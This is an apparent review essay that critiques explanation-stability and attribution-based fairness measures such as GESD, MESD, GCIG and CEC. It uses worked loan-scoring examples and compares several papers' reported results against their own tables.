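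Zhao and colleagues compared an ordinary network with two standard fairness methods and their own method, CFA, which trains a network to represent the two groups similarly both with and without the top feature. On German Credit, in percentage points:

| Method | Gap in positive predictions | $\Delta_{\text{REF}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{VEF}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 39.8 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Reduction | 24.6 | 16.1 | 23.6 |
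| Reweighting | 20.5 | 7.2 | 16.7 |
| CFA | 7.2 | 10.0 | 12.9 |

The ordinary network had the least fair outcomes but the smallest gaps in explanation quality. Results varied widely between runs (the ordinary network's $\Delta_{\text{VEF}}$ had a standard deviation of 9.0), so some of these differences may be noise. Across the study's four datasets, CFA had the best combined score for accuracy, outcomes and explanations, but it never had the smallest gap on either explanation measure.

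### GESD: the stability gap between two groups

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, turned stability into a fairness measure of its own, the Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity. They average a person's SHAP and LIME attributions into one explanation $E(x)$. Then they make many altered copies of the person, adding random noise to the features and replacing some with a baseline such as the average, which they call masking. The person's instability is the average distance between the original explanation and the copies' explanations:

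$$\Delta(x) = \text{mean}\,\|E(x) - E(\tilde{x})\|_1.$$

The stability score is $S(x) = 1/(1 + \Delta(x))$, so an explanation that never changes scores 1. For two groups, GESD is the difference between their average scores, $|\bar{S}_0 - \bar{S}_1|$. For three or more, it is the variance of the group averages, which is much smaller. Averages of 0.9 and 0.6 give a GESD of 0.3, but averages of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 give only 0.02.

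Masking can make a consistent model look unstable for some people. Under the lender's linear formula, random noise changes everyone's Shapley values by the same amount. But when the auditor replaces a feature with its average, that feature's attribution drops to zero. Masking Dana's neighbourhood therefore changes her explanation by 6 points, while the explanation for an applicant from an average neighbourhood stays the same. So GESD partly measures how far a group's members are from the average person.

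Popoola and Sheppard combined the measure with an evolutionary search called FEU, which tries many settings for a neural network and looks for a good balance of accuracy, demographic parity and GESD. They compared it with three existing methods on samples of 100 people:

| Dataset | FEU (network) | Adversarial (network) | Reductions (logistic regression) | Reweighing (logistic regression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
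| German Credit | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Portuguese grades | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Mathematics grades | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Recidivism | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

Reweighing had a GESD equal to or lower than FEU's on every dataset, although FEU searched for a low GESD and reweighing did not. Popoola and Sheppard write that both logistic-regression methods, reweighing and reductions, had lower values than FEU on three of the four datasets. Their table shows this for reweighing, but reductions had lower values than FEU on only two.

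Whether a model had a disparity at all depended on the explainer. On the recidivism data, tests for a difference between the groups gave these p-values:

| Model | SHAP | LIME | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| FEU | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

An auditor using only SHAP would clear both models, while one using only LIME would flag both. Popoola and Sheppard consider this a reason to combine explainers. But the combination flags one model and clears the other, and the experiment does not establish which verdict is right.

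### Intersectional subgroups and MESD

Comparing groups on one attribute at a time can hide a disparity. Suppose an auditor sorts people into four equally large groups by race and sex, and finds these average stability scores:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Black | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Explanations can average 0.8 for men and women, and for white and Black people, yet still score lower for a subgroup such as Black women. Computer scientists call this fairness gerrymandering. Groups defined by two or more attributes are called intersectional subgroups. The idea comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued in 1989 that looking at race and sex separately obscures discrimination against Black women.

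Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, extended their measure to such subgroups. The Multi-category Explanation Stability Disparity takes six steps:

1. Make altered copies of each person with noise and masking, as in GESD.
2. Compute SHAP and LIME attributions for the person and the copies. Scale each list so that its absolute values add up to 1, then average the two lists.
3. Score the person's stability as the average of $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the straight-line distance between the original explanation and a copy's.
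4. Average the scores within each subgroup, separately for people with each true result.
5. Pull the averages of small subgroups towards the average of everyone with the same true result. A subgroup of $n$ people keeps a share $n/(n+\lambda)$ of its own average, where the auditor chooses $\lambda$. Then combine the two results, weighting each by its share of the whole population.
6. Compare every pair of subgroups, and average the gaps with most weight on pairs that include a very unstable subgroup.

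Scaling the attributions in step 2 stops the explainer with larger numbers from dominating the average. It also caps the distance $d$ at 2, so no stability score can be below one third.

For step 6, write $S_i$ for subgroup $i$'s stability. The risk of a pair is $R_{ij} = 1 - \min(S_i, S_j)$, which depends only on its less stable member. With a cut-off $\tau$ that marks the riskiest share $\alpha$ of pairs,

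$$w_{ij} = \frac{\max(R_{ij} - \tau,\, 0)}{\sum_{k<l} \max(R_{kl} - \tau,\, 0)}, \qquad \text{MESD} = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,|S_i - S_j|.$$

Finance uses the same idea, conditional value at risk, to concentrate on the worst losses.

### A calculation with three groups

For example, an auditor might examine 400 loan applicants from groups A, B and C, with $\lambda = 20$. The average stability is 0.85 for the 280 applicants who would repay and 0.75 for the 120 who would not.

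| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay: people | 180 | 80 | 20 |
| Average stability | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| After the pull towards 0.85 | 0.895 | 0.810 | 0.725 |
| Would not repay: people | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Average stability | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| After the pull towards 0.75 | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.625 |
| Combined (70% and 30%) | 0.864 | 0.800 | 0.695 |

For example, the average for the 20 people in C who would repay gets a weight of $20/(20+20) = 0.5$, so their adjusted average is $0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.85 = 0.725$.

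The pair A and B has a risk of 0.20, and both pairs with C have a risk of 0.305. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, the cut-off is about 0.24, so the pair A and B gets no weight and the other two pairs each get a weight of one half. The gaps for those two pairs are 0.169 and 0.105, so the MESD score is 0.137.

Without the correction for small groups, C's combined stability would be 0.57 and its gap from A would be 0.30 instead of 0.169. The correction is sensible if C's low average is a fluke, but it hides much of the problem if C's explanations really are less stable. The name "empirical Bayes" usually implies that the data determine the strength of the correction, but here the auditor sets it by picking $\lambda$.

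The formula also fails when the tail is narrow. If the auditor counts only the riskiest half of pairs, or fewer, the cut-off in this example is 0.305. No pair exceeds it, so every weight and the score itself are zero, however unstable C's explanations are. Popoola and Sheppard don't report their $\alpha$ or $\lambda$, but their published scores are above zero, so they must have used a wider tail or a slightly different formula.

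### What MESD found

The most striking result comes from a recidivism dataset with four subgroups by race and sex. With an ordinary network, one subgroup had a stability of 0.73, while the others had between 0.85 and 0.88. This means that a small change to the inputs moved that subgroup's explanations by roughly 0.37 and the others' by roughly 0.14 to 0.18. The paper labels the subgroup (1, 0) but doesn't say which race and sex it is. Three existing fairness methods left the subgroup's stability at 0.73 or 0.74.

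Popoola and Sheppard's own method, UEF, raised it to 0.89, compared with 0.91 to 0.92 for the others. Like FEU, UEF searches for network settings that balance accuracy, demographic parity and the stability measure. It scores candidates on the test data, which gives it an advantage over methods that don't.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's main results. Putting the ordinary network's four stabilities into the MESD formula gives a score between 0.127 and 0.14 for any tail wide enough to produce a score above zero. But the main results show an average of 0.0156 over five splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.0293. One split scoring about 0.07 and the others almost zero would produce that pattern, so the disparity may not be a regular feature of the model. The network's near-perfect AUC of 0.998 also suggests that an input leaked the answer, as probably happened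 with COMPAS.

A chart of stabilities before the small-sample correction shows the same subgroup at 0.65 and the others between 0.72 and 0.75. The paper first attributes the low value to the subgroup's small size, then cites it as a disparity that outcome metrics can't detect. Both could be partly true, but the paper gives no margin of error to help separate them. The chart must also come from a different run than the stabilities above, because the correction would change the large subgroups' values too little to explain the difference.

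On Adult, with eight subgroups by age, race and sex, stability was almost equal:

| Method | MESD | EO gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.0012 | 0.772 |
| Reweighing | 0.0013 | 0.715 |
| Reductions | 0.0043 | 0.735 |
| Adversarial | 0.0016 | 0.637 |
| UEF | 0.0006 | 0.526 |

UEF halved the ordinary network's MESD score, but a reduction of 0.0006 on a scale from one third to 1 is too small to matter in practice. The outcome metric showed very large disparities. The MESD score also depends on the auditor's settings. Raising the noise from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the score from about 0.001 to 0.006, a larger change than the difference between any two methods. Using SHAP alone also gave higher scores than using LIME alone.

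The text does not match the tables on some important points. It cites reductions as a method with fair outcomes but unfair explanations because it had the lowest EO gap on the recidivism data, but the table shows that its gap was the highest, at 0.350. The text also states that UEF "fully dominates all baselines". By the paper's own count, UEF was undominated (no other method beat it on AUC, EO gap and MESD at once) in 12 of 15 trials, the best total. But adversarial training did better on German Credit, and two methods did better on the recidivism data.

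### Does instability belong to the model or to the explainer?

Popoola and Sheppard chose stability because, they argue, explanations should differ between people with different features but be equally reliable across groups. If white men get stable explanations and Black women get noisy ones, the process is unfair even when the predictions are statistically fair. The argument has some force, because an applicant whose explanation changes after a trivial correction to her file can't tell what to improve. Comparing stability also means the auditor doesn't have to match people across groups.

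However, the argument infers an unfair decision process from unreliable explanations, and one can occur without the other. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) notes that some researchers blame instability on the explainer, while others blame abrupt changes in the model's behaviour. Dai and colleagues hold that gaps in fidelity or consistency always come from the explanation method, but that gaps in stability or sparsity could come from either the method or the model.

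The choice of explainer can change which model appears more stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three networks that classify chest X-rays. They measured how much each network's heat maps from before and after further training overlapped, with 1 meaning perfect overlap. With one method of drawing the maps, InceptionV3 scored higher than DenseNet201 (0.777 versus 0.699). With another, DenseNet201 scored higher (0.690 versus 0.643). Their test changes the network instead of the input, but GESD and MESD results may also depend on the explainer, as Popoola and Sheppard's conflicting p-values for SHAP and LIME suggest.

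An explainer can also give some groups worse explanations without using group membership. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), explanations written by language models were less faithful for some groups because the errors came from feature values that were more common in those groups.

Sparse data can have a similar effect. SHAP and LIME may test the model on unrealistic combinations of features where a group has few members. The model may also behave erratically there because it had few examples to learn from. Such behavior would be a real disadvantage for the group, but it wouldn't necessarily mean that the model applies different criteria to them.

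A single smooth model can give some people less stable explanations than others, because the same small change in inputs can shift their predictions by different amounts. Suppose a logistic regression approves anyone with at least a 50% predicted chance of repaying. A change that multiplies the odds of repaying by 1.1 raises a 50% prediction by 2.4 percentage points, but a 95% prediction by only 0.4. The Shapley values of the applicant at 50% must therefore move by at least 2.4 points in total, while those of the applicant at 95% may hardly move. If more of group B is near the 50% threshold, group B will tend to get less stable explanations from the same model.

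MESD's scaling removes some of this effect but adds another. Under the lender's linear formula, Dana scores 52, and so does an applicant who earns $62,000, owes $19,000 and is otherwise average. A $2,000 raise would give each of them 1 more point for income. Dana's attributions were already large, so their proportions barely change, and the Shapley part of her explanation has a stability of 0.96. The other applicant's only attributions were 1 point each for income and debt, so the same raise lowers stability to 0.81.

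An auditor can separate some of these causes. Explaining the same person's prediction repeatedly shows how much the explanation varies because of the explainer's random sampling. Comparing people with similar predicted chances reduces the effect of being near the pass mark. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring the change in an explanation relative to the change in the input, the model's internal representation or its output. If the output changes a lot, the explanation should change too. For text, *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, which rules out most other differences between the groups.

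The auditor can also test the model without the explainer by adding the same noise to each applicant's features and counting how often the decision changes. If decisions change more often for group B, the model itself is less stable for that group. If they don't, but group B's explanations still change more, the cause may be the explainer or a change in the model's scores too small to alter a decision.

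## Does a difference in explanations show unequal treatment?

Only some differences in explanations between groups show that a model treats the groups differently, though auditors who find a difference often conclude that it does. In one simple case, the model takes sex as an input, and sex gets a nonzero Shapley value when the auditor fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones. The model's output then depends on sex. But most of the measures also compare attributions for ordinary features such as income, and these can differ between groups even when the model applies one rule to everyone.

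### One formula, different explanations

Suppose a lender scores applicants only on income, giving 20 points plus half a point for each thousand dollars. Someone with the average income of $60,000 scores 50. If two equally large groups, A and B, have average incomes of $66,000 and $54,000, then relative to that score, income adds an average of 3 points in A and subtracts an average of 3 in B. But two people with the same income always get the same score and the same explanation, whatever their group.

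This lender fails the Equal Treatment test of Mougan and colleagues, which trains a classifier, called an inspector, to predict people's group from their attributions. If incomes in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $20,000, the inspector has an AUC of about 0.66, compared with 0.5 if attributions were independent of group. The AUC would be the same with any other nonzero weight on income, or if the inspector used only raw incomes.

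The same thing happens with more features. For a linear model explained from a shared average, the attribution of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, so the groups' average attributions differ by

$$\bar{\phi}_{j,B} - \bar{\phi}_{j,A} = w_j\,(\bar{x}_{j,B} - \bar{x}_{j,A}).$$

In a linear model, a feature's average attribution is the same in both groups only if the model ignores the feature or the groups have the same average value for it. Equal treatment requires more, because the whole list of attributions must be independent of group. Each attribution is the feature's value minus a constant, multiplied by a weight, so the value can be recovered whenever the weight is nonzero. A linear model without group as an input therefore meets this requirement exactly when the features it uses have the same joint distribution in both groups. The weights matter only in determining which features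 the model uses.

This description fits Mougan and colleagues' "indirect" simulation, in which the model uses a feature related to group. They call the result unfairness in both the data and the model, though the model has only learned the true relationship.

Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG), which explains each person once with each group's average as the baseline, has the same problem. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard calculate the unscaled disparity for a linear model by multiplying each feature's weight by the gap between the groups' averages for that feature, then adding up the squares of these products. For the lender with four features, the products are −6 for income, +4 for debt, +4 for job years and −6 for the neighbourhood default rate. The disparity is therefore 104 for every applicant, and the lender could bring it to zero only by ignoring all four features.

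Scaling the explanations to the same length makes the results stranger, because an average applicant can then have a larger distance than a less typical one. An applicant who is exactly average on everything has attributions of −3, +2, +2 and −3 when measured from A's average, and +3, −2, −2 and +3 when measured from B's. After scaling, these lists are 2 apart, the largest distance possible. Dana, who is less typical, had a distance of only 0.34 under the same formula.

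### Which average to measure from

Popoola and Sheppard give two reasons for using separate group averages in GCIG: a single reference may obscure the context of each group, and keeping the person fixed makes the comparison controlled. Each explanation is meant to show which features distinguish the person from a typical member of one group with the same true result. But if the groups have different averages, the same person will differ from a typical member of group A in one way and from a typical member of group B in another. Explanations that accurately describe both differences are not evidence that the model applies two standards.

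In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard themselves treat separate references as a source of error. In their example, the two people earn $60,000 and $62,000, and their groups average $50,000 and $55,000. At one point per thousand dollars, separate references give them 10 and 7 points for income. The difference has two parts:

$$10 - 7 = \underbrace{(60 - 62)}_{\text{incomes}} + \underbrace{(55 - 50)}_{\text{references}} = -2 + 5.$$

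Popoola and Sheppard attribute the whole 3-point difference to the references, but the references create a 5-point difference and the gap in incomes reduces it by 2. If the reference is $50,000 for both people, they get 10 and 12 points, and the 2-point difference matches their incomes.

They call the second part of the equation spurious because it depends on the groups' averages, not on discrimination. GCIG compares a person with themselves, so the first part is always zero. For a linear model, GCIG's unscaled disparity therefore consists entirely of the second part, which the same researchers call spurious elsewhere. With a neural network, the disparity could also reflect real changes in how the network responds along the two paths, but an auditor could not separate these from the effect of the averages.

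Using one reference for everyone solves this problem, and for a linear model the choice of reference doesn't change the gap between groups. Suppose a lender takes 10 points off the score of everyone in group B. If the reference is the average of two equally large groups, membership adds 5 points in A and subtracts 5 in B. If the reference is group A, membership adds nothing in A and subtracts 10 in B, so the gap is still 10 points.

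Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, argues for using the privileged group as the baseline. He replaces the protected attributes and their proxies with that group's values and records how much the score changes. He warns that using the average as the baseline would confuse group membership with biased treatment, because the score could change even if the decision used no protected information. This is mistaken, because changing features that the model doesn't use has no effect on the score, whatever values replace them. But his method avoids the problem with income, because it leaves the features he considers legitimate unchanged.

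### What score would a fair model get?

Using a shared reference does not remove the differences between the people being compared. Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC) matches each person with the most similar person in the other group and measures the angle between their explanations. A fair model gets a score of zero only if the matches are perfect or the people in each pair happen to have attributions in the same proportions.

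Popoola and Sheppard show how much this can matter using synthetic data on 10,000 people with 20 features each. Ten financial features were unrelated to group, five proxies had averages that differed between the groups by half a standard deviation, and five features were noise. Only the financial features and some random error determined the true results. A network trained without any fairness constraint had an AUC of 0.992, so it had learned the true rule well. Yet its average CEC score was 0.293, and 38.9% of people were in Regime B, which Popoola and Sheppard call hidden bias.

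They attribute these figures to moderate procedural bias "embedded by design", but nothing in the design made the correct decision depend on group. They acknowledge that a model that treats all groups identically can score above zero when matched people differ. They say the quality of the matches limits this residual, but they don't estimate its size.

By a rough calculation, it could be nearly the whole score. Suppose the ten financial features are independent and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and a linear model gives all ten the same weight for everyone. If the training set has 8,000 people, split evenly by group and true result, each person has about 2,000 possible matches. The closest match is typically about 1.7 away, compared with about 4.5 for two people picked at random. A typical person is about 3.2 from the average, so moving 1.7 away changes the direction of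 their attributions by a little over 30 degrees. The CEC score would then be about 0.28, even though the model doesn't use group or its proxies.

If the cut-off for Regime B was about 0.3, many of these pairs would exceed it. Small weights on the proxies or noise features, which the matching ignored, could easily raise the average to 0.293. Training a network to lower the score reduced the average only to 0.275 and the share in Regime B only to 30.0%, as we would expect if imperfect matches caused most of the disparity.

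An auditor could test this by matching people within their own group. If the within-group score were also about 0.29, the cross-group score would not be evidence of bias. The auditor would need to keep the number of candidates the same for both scores, because a larger pool contains closer matches.

Shuffling the group labels gives another null score. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) does this to compare errors between groups, keeping the group sizes the same. For CEC, the auditor would have to find new matches after every shuffle. In real data, shuffled groups overlap more than the original ones, so their matches tend to be closer. A score above the shuffled one might then reflect poorer matches, so the auditor should compare pairs that are equally far apart.

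Shuffling labels only within matched pairs would keep the matches fixed, but it doesn't work for every measure. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate when they act, uses this kind of shuffle on sets of matched profiles. It warns that a statistic based only on the highest and lowest value in each set never changes under the shuffle, so the p-value is always 1. CEC has the same problem if the reference is fixed, because the distance between two explanations doesn't depend on which one has which label.

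A signed difference would avoid this. Suppose income adds one point more for the A member in half of the pairs and one point more for the B member in the rest. The average size of the difference is 1 point, but the average of A minus B is zero. If the lender instead gives every A member an extra point, the signed average is 1, and randomly swapping the labels within each of 100 pairs would almost never produce a value that large. However, if group A earns more overall, the A member of a pair will often earn slightly more too, so some of the signed difference can come from the remaining income gaps within pairs.

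A null score accounts for chance and poor matching, but it doesn't make a whole-group comparison valid evidence of unequal treatment. With a large sample, the lender that looks only at income would have an AUC well above the value for shuffled labels. The difference would be statistically significant, but it would still arise because B earns less.

### LIME, SHAP and DiCE on the same models

The conclusion also depends on the method that produces the explanations. Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) compared three methods in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, using the Adult data and 2023 census data from California and Louisiana. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, to predict high income from inputs that included sex and race. They used LIME and SHAP to explain favourable predictions. DiCE looks for small changes that would reverse a decision, so they applied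 it to unfavourable ones.

For LIME and SHAP, the table gives the difference between groups in the average contribution of the protected attribute. A positive difference favours men or White people. (The paper describes the subtraction the other way round, but its discussion of the results for sex fits this reading.) For DiCE, it gives the percentage-point difference in how often women or Black people had to change the attribute to get a favourable prediction.

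| Attribute and dataset | LIME | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, Adult | 0.132 | 0.014 | 43 |
| Sex, California | 0.116 | 0.076 | 10 |
| Sex, Louisiana | 0.216 | 0.194 | 16 |
| Race, Adult | 0.002 | −0.092 | 66 |
| Race, California | 0.030 | 0.000 | 52 |
| Race, Louisiana | 0.095 | 0.085 | 62 |

LIME and SHAP agree fairly well on the Louisiana data, where the gaps in outcomes were largest, but not on Adult. On Adult, the gap for sex is more than nine times as large with LIME as with SHAP. For race, LIME shows almost no difference, SHAP shows one that favours Black people, and DiCE shows the table's largest disadvantage for Black people. In all three datasets, LIME shows a larger gap for sex than for race, while DiCE shows the reverse.

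Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because the methods measure different quantities and DiCE explained different people. The samples are also small, with 100 people per group and type of outcome for Adult and California and 50 for Louisiana. But an auditor who used only one method would not see the disagreement.

Papanikou and colleagues conclude that the methods are consistent. They base this on a test that replaced features with their average values, starting with those each method ranked highest, and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. For 500 people from Adult, all three rankings did better than a random order. This shows that each method finds features that affect the model's predictions, but the methods could still differ on which group a feature favours.

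How an auditor combines individual explanations can also affect whether treatment looks equal. With LIME on the Adult dataset, the average size of sex's contribution was almost the same for men and women, but the contribution was mostly negative for women.

Explanation methods also often disagree outside fairness research. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey traces many such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, including the reference input and how the method fills in missing features. When two methods make different choices, the question of which is correct may have no answer. An auditor can learn more from a disagreement after giving both methods the same reference input.

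Different models can also produce different explanations for the same decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared pairs of models that agreed on a prediction, using 20 datasets. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed, and in 8.0% the models had none of the three in common. A fairness audit might therefore flag sex in a logistic regression but not in boosted trees that made the same prediction. Repeated runs on the same model gave identical attributions, so the explainer didn't cause the differences. The difference in explanations was informative here because the models used different features to reach the same answer.

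Agreement between methods offers only limited reassurance. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses both integrated gradients and SHAP, on the grounds that a fairness conclusion is less likely to be an artefact of one explainer if both support it. But for a linear model with a shared average as the reference, the two methods give identical attributions. For the lender that considers only income, both would show income counting for A and against B. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from these correct attributions that the lender has a separate rule for each group.

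### When the differing feature is a proxy

Mougan and colleagues make a good reply to the one-formula objection by pointing out that ordinary features often act as proxies for protected ones. A lender that uses an income rule in group A's neighbourhoods and a job-tenure rule in group B's formally has a single formula. So does a lender that uses the neighbourhood default rate because it wants fewer customers from group B. In both cases, differing attributions could lead an auditor to examine the role of neighbourhood, while a test that only switched people's race would find nothing.

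Papanikou and colleagues found signs of this kind of substitution when they retrained their models without sex. On Adult, marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household) became more influential, and the gap in favourable predictions between men and women fell only from 16.5 to 15.2 percentage points. In Louisiana, the gap fell from 25.6 to 12.9 points.

However, the same pattern of attributions can come from a legitimate feature on which the groups differ. At the lender with four features, income and neighbourhood each cost the average B applicant 6 points relative to the average A applicant. Three auditors could agree on every attribution and still disagree about how much of this difference is unfair. One who accepts both features would object to none of it, one who rejects only neighbourhood would object to 6 points, and one who also rejects income because of past discrimination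 in employment would object to 12.

Researchers disagree about which features are legitimate, even on the same data. On the Adult dataset, Barach counts education as merit, Popoola and Sheppard leave it out of their financial features as a potential proxy, and Mougan and colleagues call it a "highly discriminatory proxy". Barach treats age as a protected attribute on Adult but as a legitimate feature on COMPAS. Popoola and Sheppard warn that some occupation categories may be demographically imbalanced, but they still match people on occupation.

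Popoola and Sheppard's survey defines fairness as $E \perp G \mid R$, meaning that the explanation $E$ must be independent of group $G$ among people with the same relevant features $R$. The survey counts all features as relevant except the protected attribute and its proxies.

Suppose the auditor explains everyone's predictions against the same reference, with a method that always gives the same answer for the same input. If $R$ includes every feature the model uses, the model passes automatically. It can fail only through a feature the auditor left out of $R$, such as race itself or the neighbourhood default rate. The verdict on a model therefore depends heavily on the list of proxies.

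At the other extreme, an auditor could leave out every feature that carries information about group. What remains in $R$ would then be independent of group, and a rule of probability gives

$$E \perp G \mid R \quad \text{and} \quad R \perp G \quad \Longrightarrow \quad E \perp G.$$

The right-hand side is Mougan and colleagues' definition of equal treatment. The survey's definition thus forbids either little more than direct use of race or any difference in attributions between groups, depending on which proxies the auditor lists.

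The definition also conflicts with one of the measures the survey derives from it. The survey says that GCIG's formula for linear models describes the condition the weights must meet under the definition. But if all four of the lender's features count as relevant, the lender satisfies the definition even though its GCIG disparity is 104.

Fairness may sometimes even require different explanations. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) starts from the idea that equivalent abilities should receive similar treatment, even if they take different forms in different groups. It maps an explanation for a male applicant to a counterpart for female applicants and checks whether both lead to the same decision. The mapping may have to include the protected attribute or its proxies. Suppose a lender wants evidence of steady work, and people in B mostly have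 seasonal jobs in one trade. Their years in the trade might be as good evidence of steady work as years with one employer are for people in A. A lender that accepted both would give the groups different explanations to apply the same standard, but someone would have to decide that the two kinds of experience are equivalent.

Even after an auditor has decided which features are improper, attributions can be a poor guide to which decisions those features changed. Suppose the lender's auditor considers only the neighbourhood default rate improper. One applicant scores 22, after losing 10 points to debt and 18 to the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood accounts for 64% of the total attribution, but with an average neighbourhood the applicant would score 40 and the lender would still refuse. Another applicant gains 10 points from income and loses 8 to debt and 3 to the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood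 accounts for only 14% of the total attribution, but it lowers the score from 52 to 49, which changes the decision from approval to refusal.

Barach tested this on the Adult dataset by trying to identify the decisions that changed when he replaced the protected features. Ranking decisions by the share of attribution that came from those features gave an AUC of 0.265, much worse than guessing. Ranking them by how far the score moved after the replacement gave an AUC of 0.963, partly because he used the same replacement to define which decisions had changed. When he corrected the decisions he had flagged, the two groups' approval rates moved closer together but remained unequal, because the features he had classed as merit were correlated with the protected attributes.

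## Can a model with equal explanations still be unfair?

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and clear an unfair model because its explanations match across groups. How easily this happens depends on what the auditor compares. If people's full lists of attributions have the same distribution in both groups, so do their scores. Weaker comparisons guarantee less, and even comparing the full lists doesn't cover how a lender uses the scores.

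### A protected attribute with zero attribution

Many auditors first check the attribution of the protected attribute itself. Mougan and colleagues prove that, for a linear model whose features are all independent, this attribution is zero for everyone if and only if the scores are independent of group. Real features are rarely independent, though, and their paper also gives an example in which the check fails.

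Suppose a feature $x$ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and a person's group depends on $x^2$. People with −1 or 1 are in the "inner" group, and people with −2 or 2 are in the "outer" group. A lender's model uses only $x$. It computes a score of $45 + 4x$ and approves anyone who scores at least 50.

| $x$ | Group | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Outer | 37 | Refuse |
| −1 | Inner | 41 | Refuse |
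| 1 | Inner | 49 | Refuse |
| 2 | Outer | 53 | Approve |

The lender approves half of the outer group and nobody in the inner group, but group membership has a Shapley value of zero for everyone under both ways of filling in unknown features. The "interventional" method ignores correlations between features, so revealing someone's group doesn't change the expected score, because the model doesn't use group membership. The "observational" method uses those correlations, but learning that someone is in the outer group shows only that $x$ is −2 or 2, which average to zero, so the expected score stays at 45.

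For a model with weight $\beta$ on $x$, and an average $x$ of zero, the observational attribution of group is

$$\phi_{\text{group}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\, E[x \mid \text{group}].$$

The observational method can therefore detect a proxy whose average differs between groups. Suppose a lender's model has only two features, group and the neighbourhood default rate, and it gives the default rate a weight of −1.5 and ignores group. If the default rate averages 8% overall and 10% in group B, the observational method attributes −1.5 points to belonging to B, while the interventional method attributes zero. In Mougan and colleagues' example, the groups differ in the spread of $x$ but not its average, so neither method detects anything.

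Comparing average attributions doesn't help either, because $x$ adds zero on average in both groups. The full distributions do differ, since $x$ adds or subtracts 8 points in the outer group and 4 in the inner one. A decision tree could use this to identify everyone's group, but Mougan and colleagues' usual inspector, a logistic regression, would have an AUC of 0.5.

The lender may have a good reason to use $x$. But its decisions still depend on group, and an auditor who relied on the zero attribution would miss this.

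### One score with two pass marks

Unequal treatment can also occur after the model has computed its score. Suppose the lender uses its original four-feature formula for everyone but requires a score of 50 from group A and 54 from group B. The lender now refuses Dana, who is in group B and scores 52, but approves an applicant from group A with the same finances.

This openly treats the groups unequally, yet the attributions of the score are the same as with a single pass mark. Every measure computed from them is therefore unchanged, whether it compares matched people, people with copies of themselves assigned to a different group, or whole populations. If scores in both groups follow the same bell curve, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the lender approves 50% of A and 34% of B.

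A demographic parity test would flag this lender, but not if the average score in B were 54. The lender would then approve half of each group while still requiring 4 more points from every applicant in B. An auditor could detect this by comparing decisions for applicants from different groups who have the same score.

Another solution is to explain the decision instead of the score. The reference is an applicant from A who scores 50, and approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. Raising this applicant's score to 52 doesn't change the decision, but moving the applicant to B turns the approval into a refusal. If score and group are the two features, Dana's group gets an attribution of −1 and her score gets 0.

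Gradient methods can't explain a yes-or-no decision directly, since it has no useful slope. In their experiments with Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG), Popoola and Sheppard compute attributions for the network's raw score, before any pass mark applies. This makes the gradients more informative but leaves the pass marks out of the audit.

### The same attribution for different behaviour

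Matching attributions don't even show that a model would respond to two people in the same way. Suppose three lenders score people only on income, and they agree on the score of someone who earns $60,000, the reference, and on the score of someone who earns $70,000.

| Lender | Score as income rises from $60,000 | Attribution of income at $70,000 | Effect of a further $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Rises by 0.5 points per $1,000 | +5 | +0.5 |
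| Second | Rises by 1 point per $1,000 up to $65,000, then stays level | +5 | 0 |
| Third | Rises by 1.5 points per $1,000 up to $65,000, then falls by 0.5 | +5 | −0.5 |

Both Shapley values and integrated gradients give +5 in all three cases, because the attribution must equal the difference between the two scores. The applicant therefore can't tell from this number whether a raise would help.

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. It covers any attribution method that is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and the reference score, and linear, meaning that adding two models together also adds their attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. For such methods, using attributions to infer how a model behaves near a particular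 person can be no better than random guessing. In the worst case, a test based on them is no more likely to report a behaviour when it is present than when it is absent.

The theorems apply only if the reference lies outside the neighbourhood in question and the class of models is flexible enough to change elsewhere without changing near the person. Neural networks easily meet the second condition. Linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere. For them, dividing an attribution by the person's distance from the average gives the weight exactly. The theorems show only that attributions can fail, not that they fail for every network.

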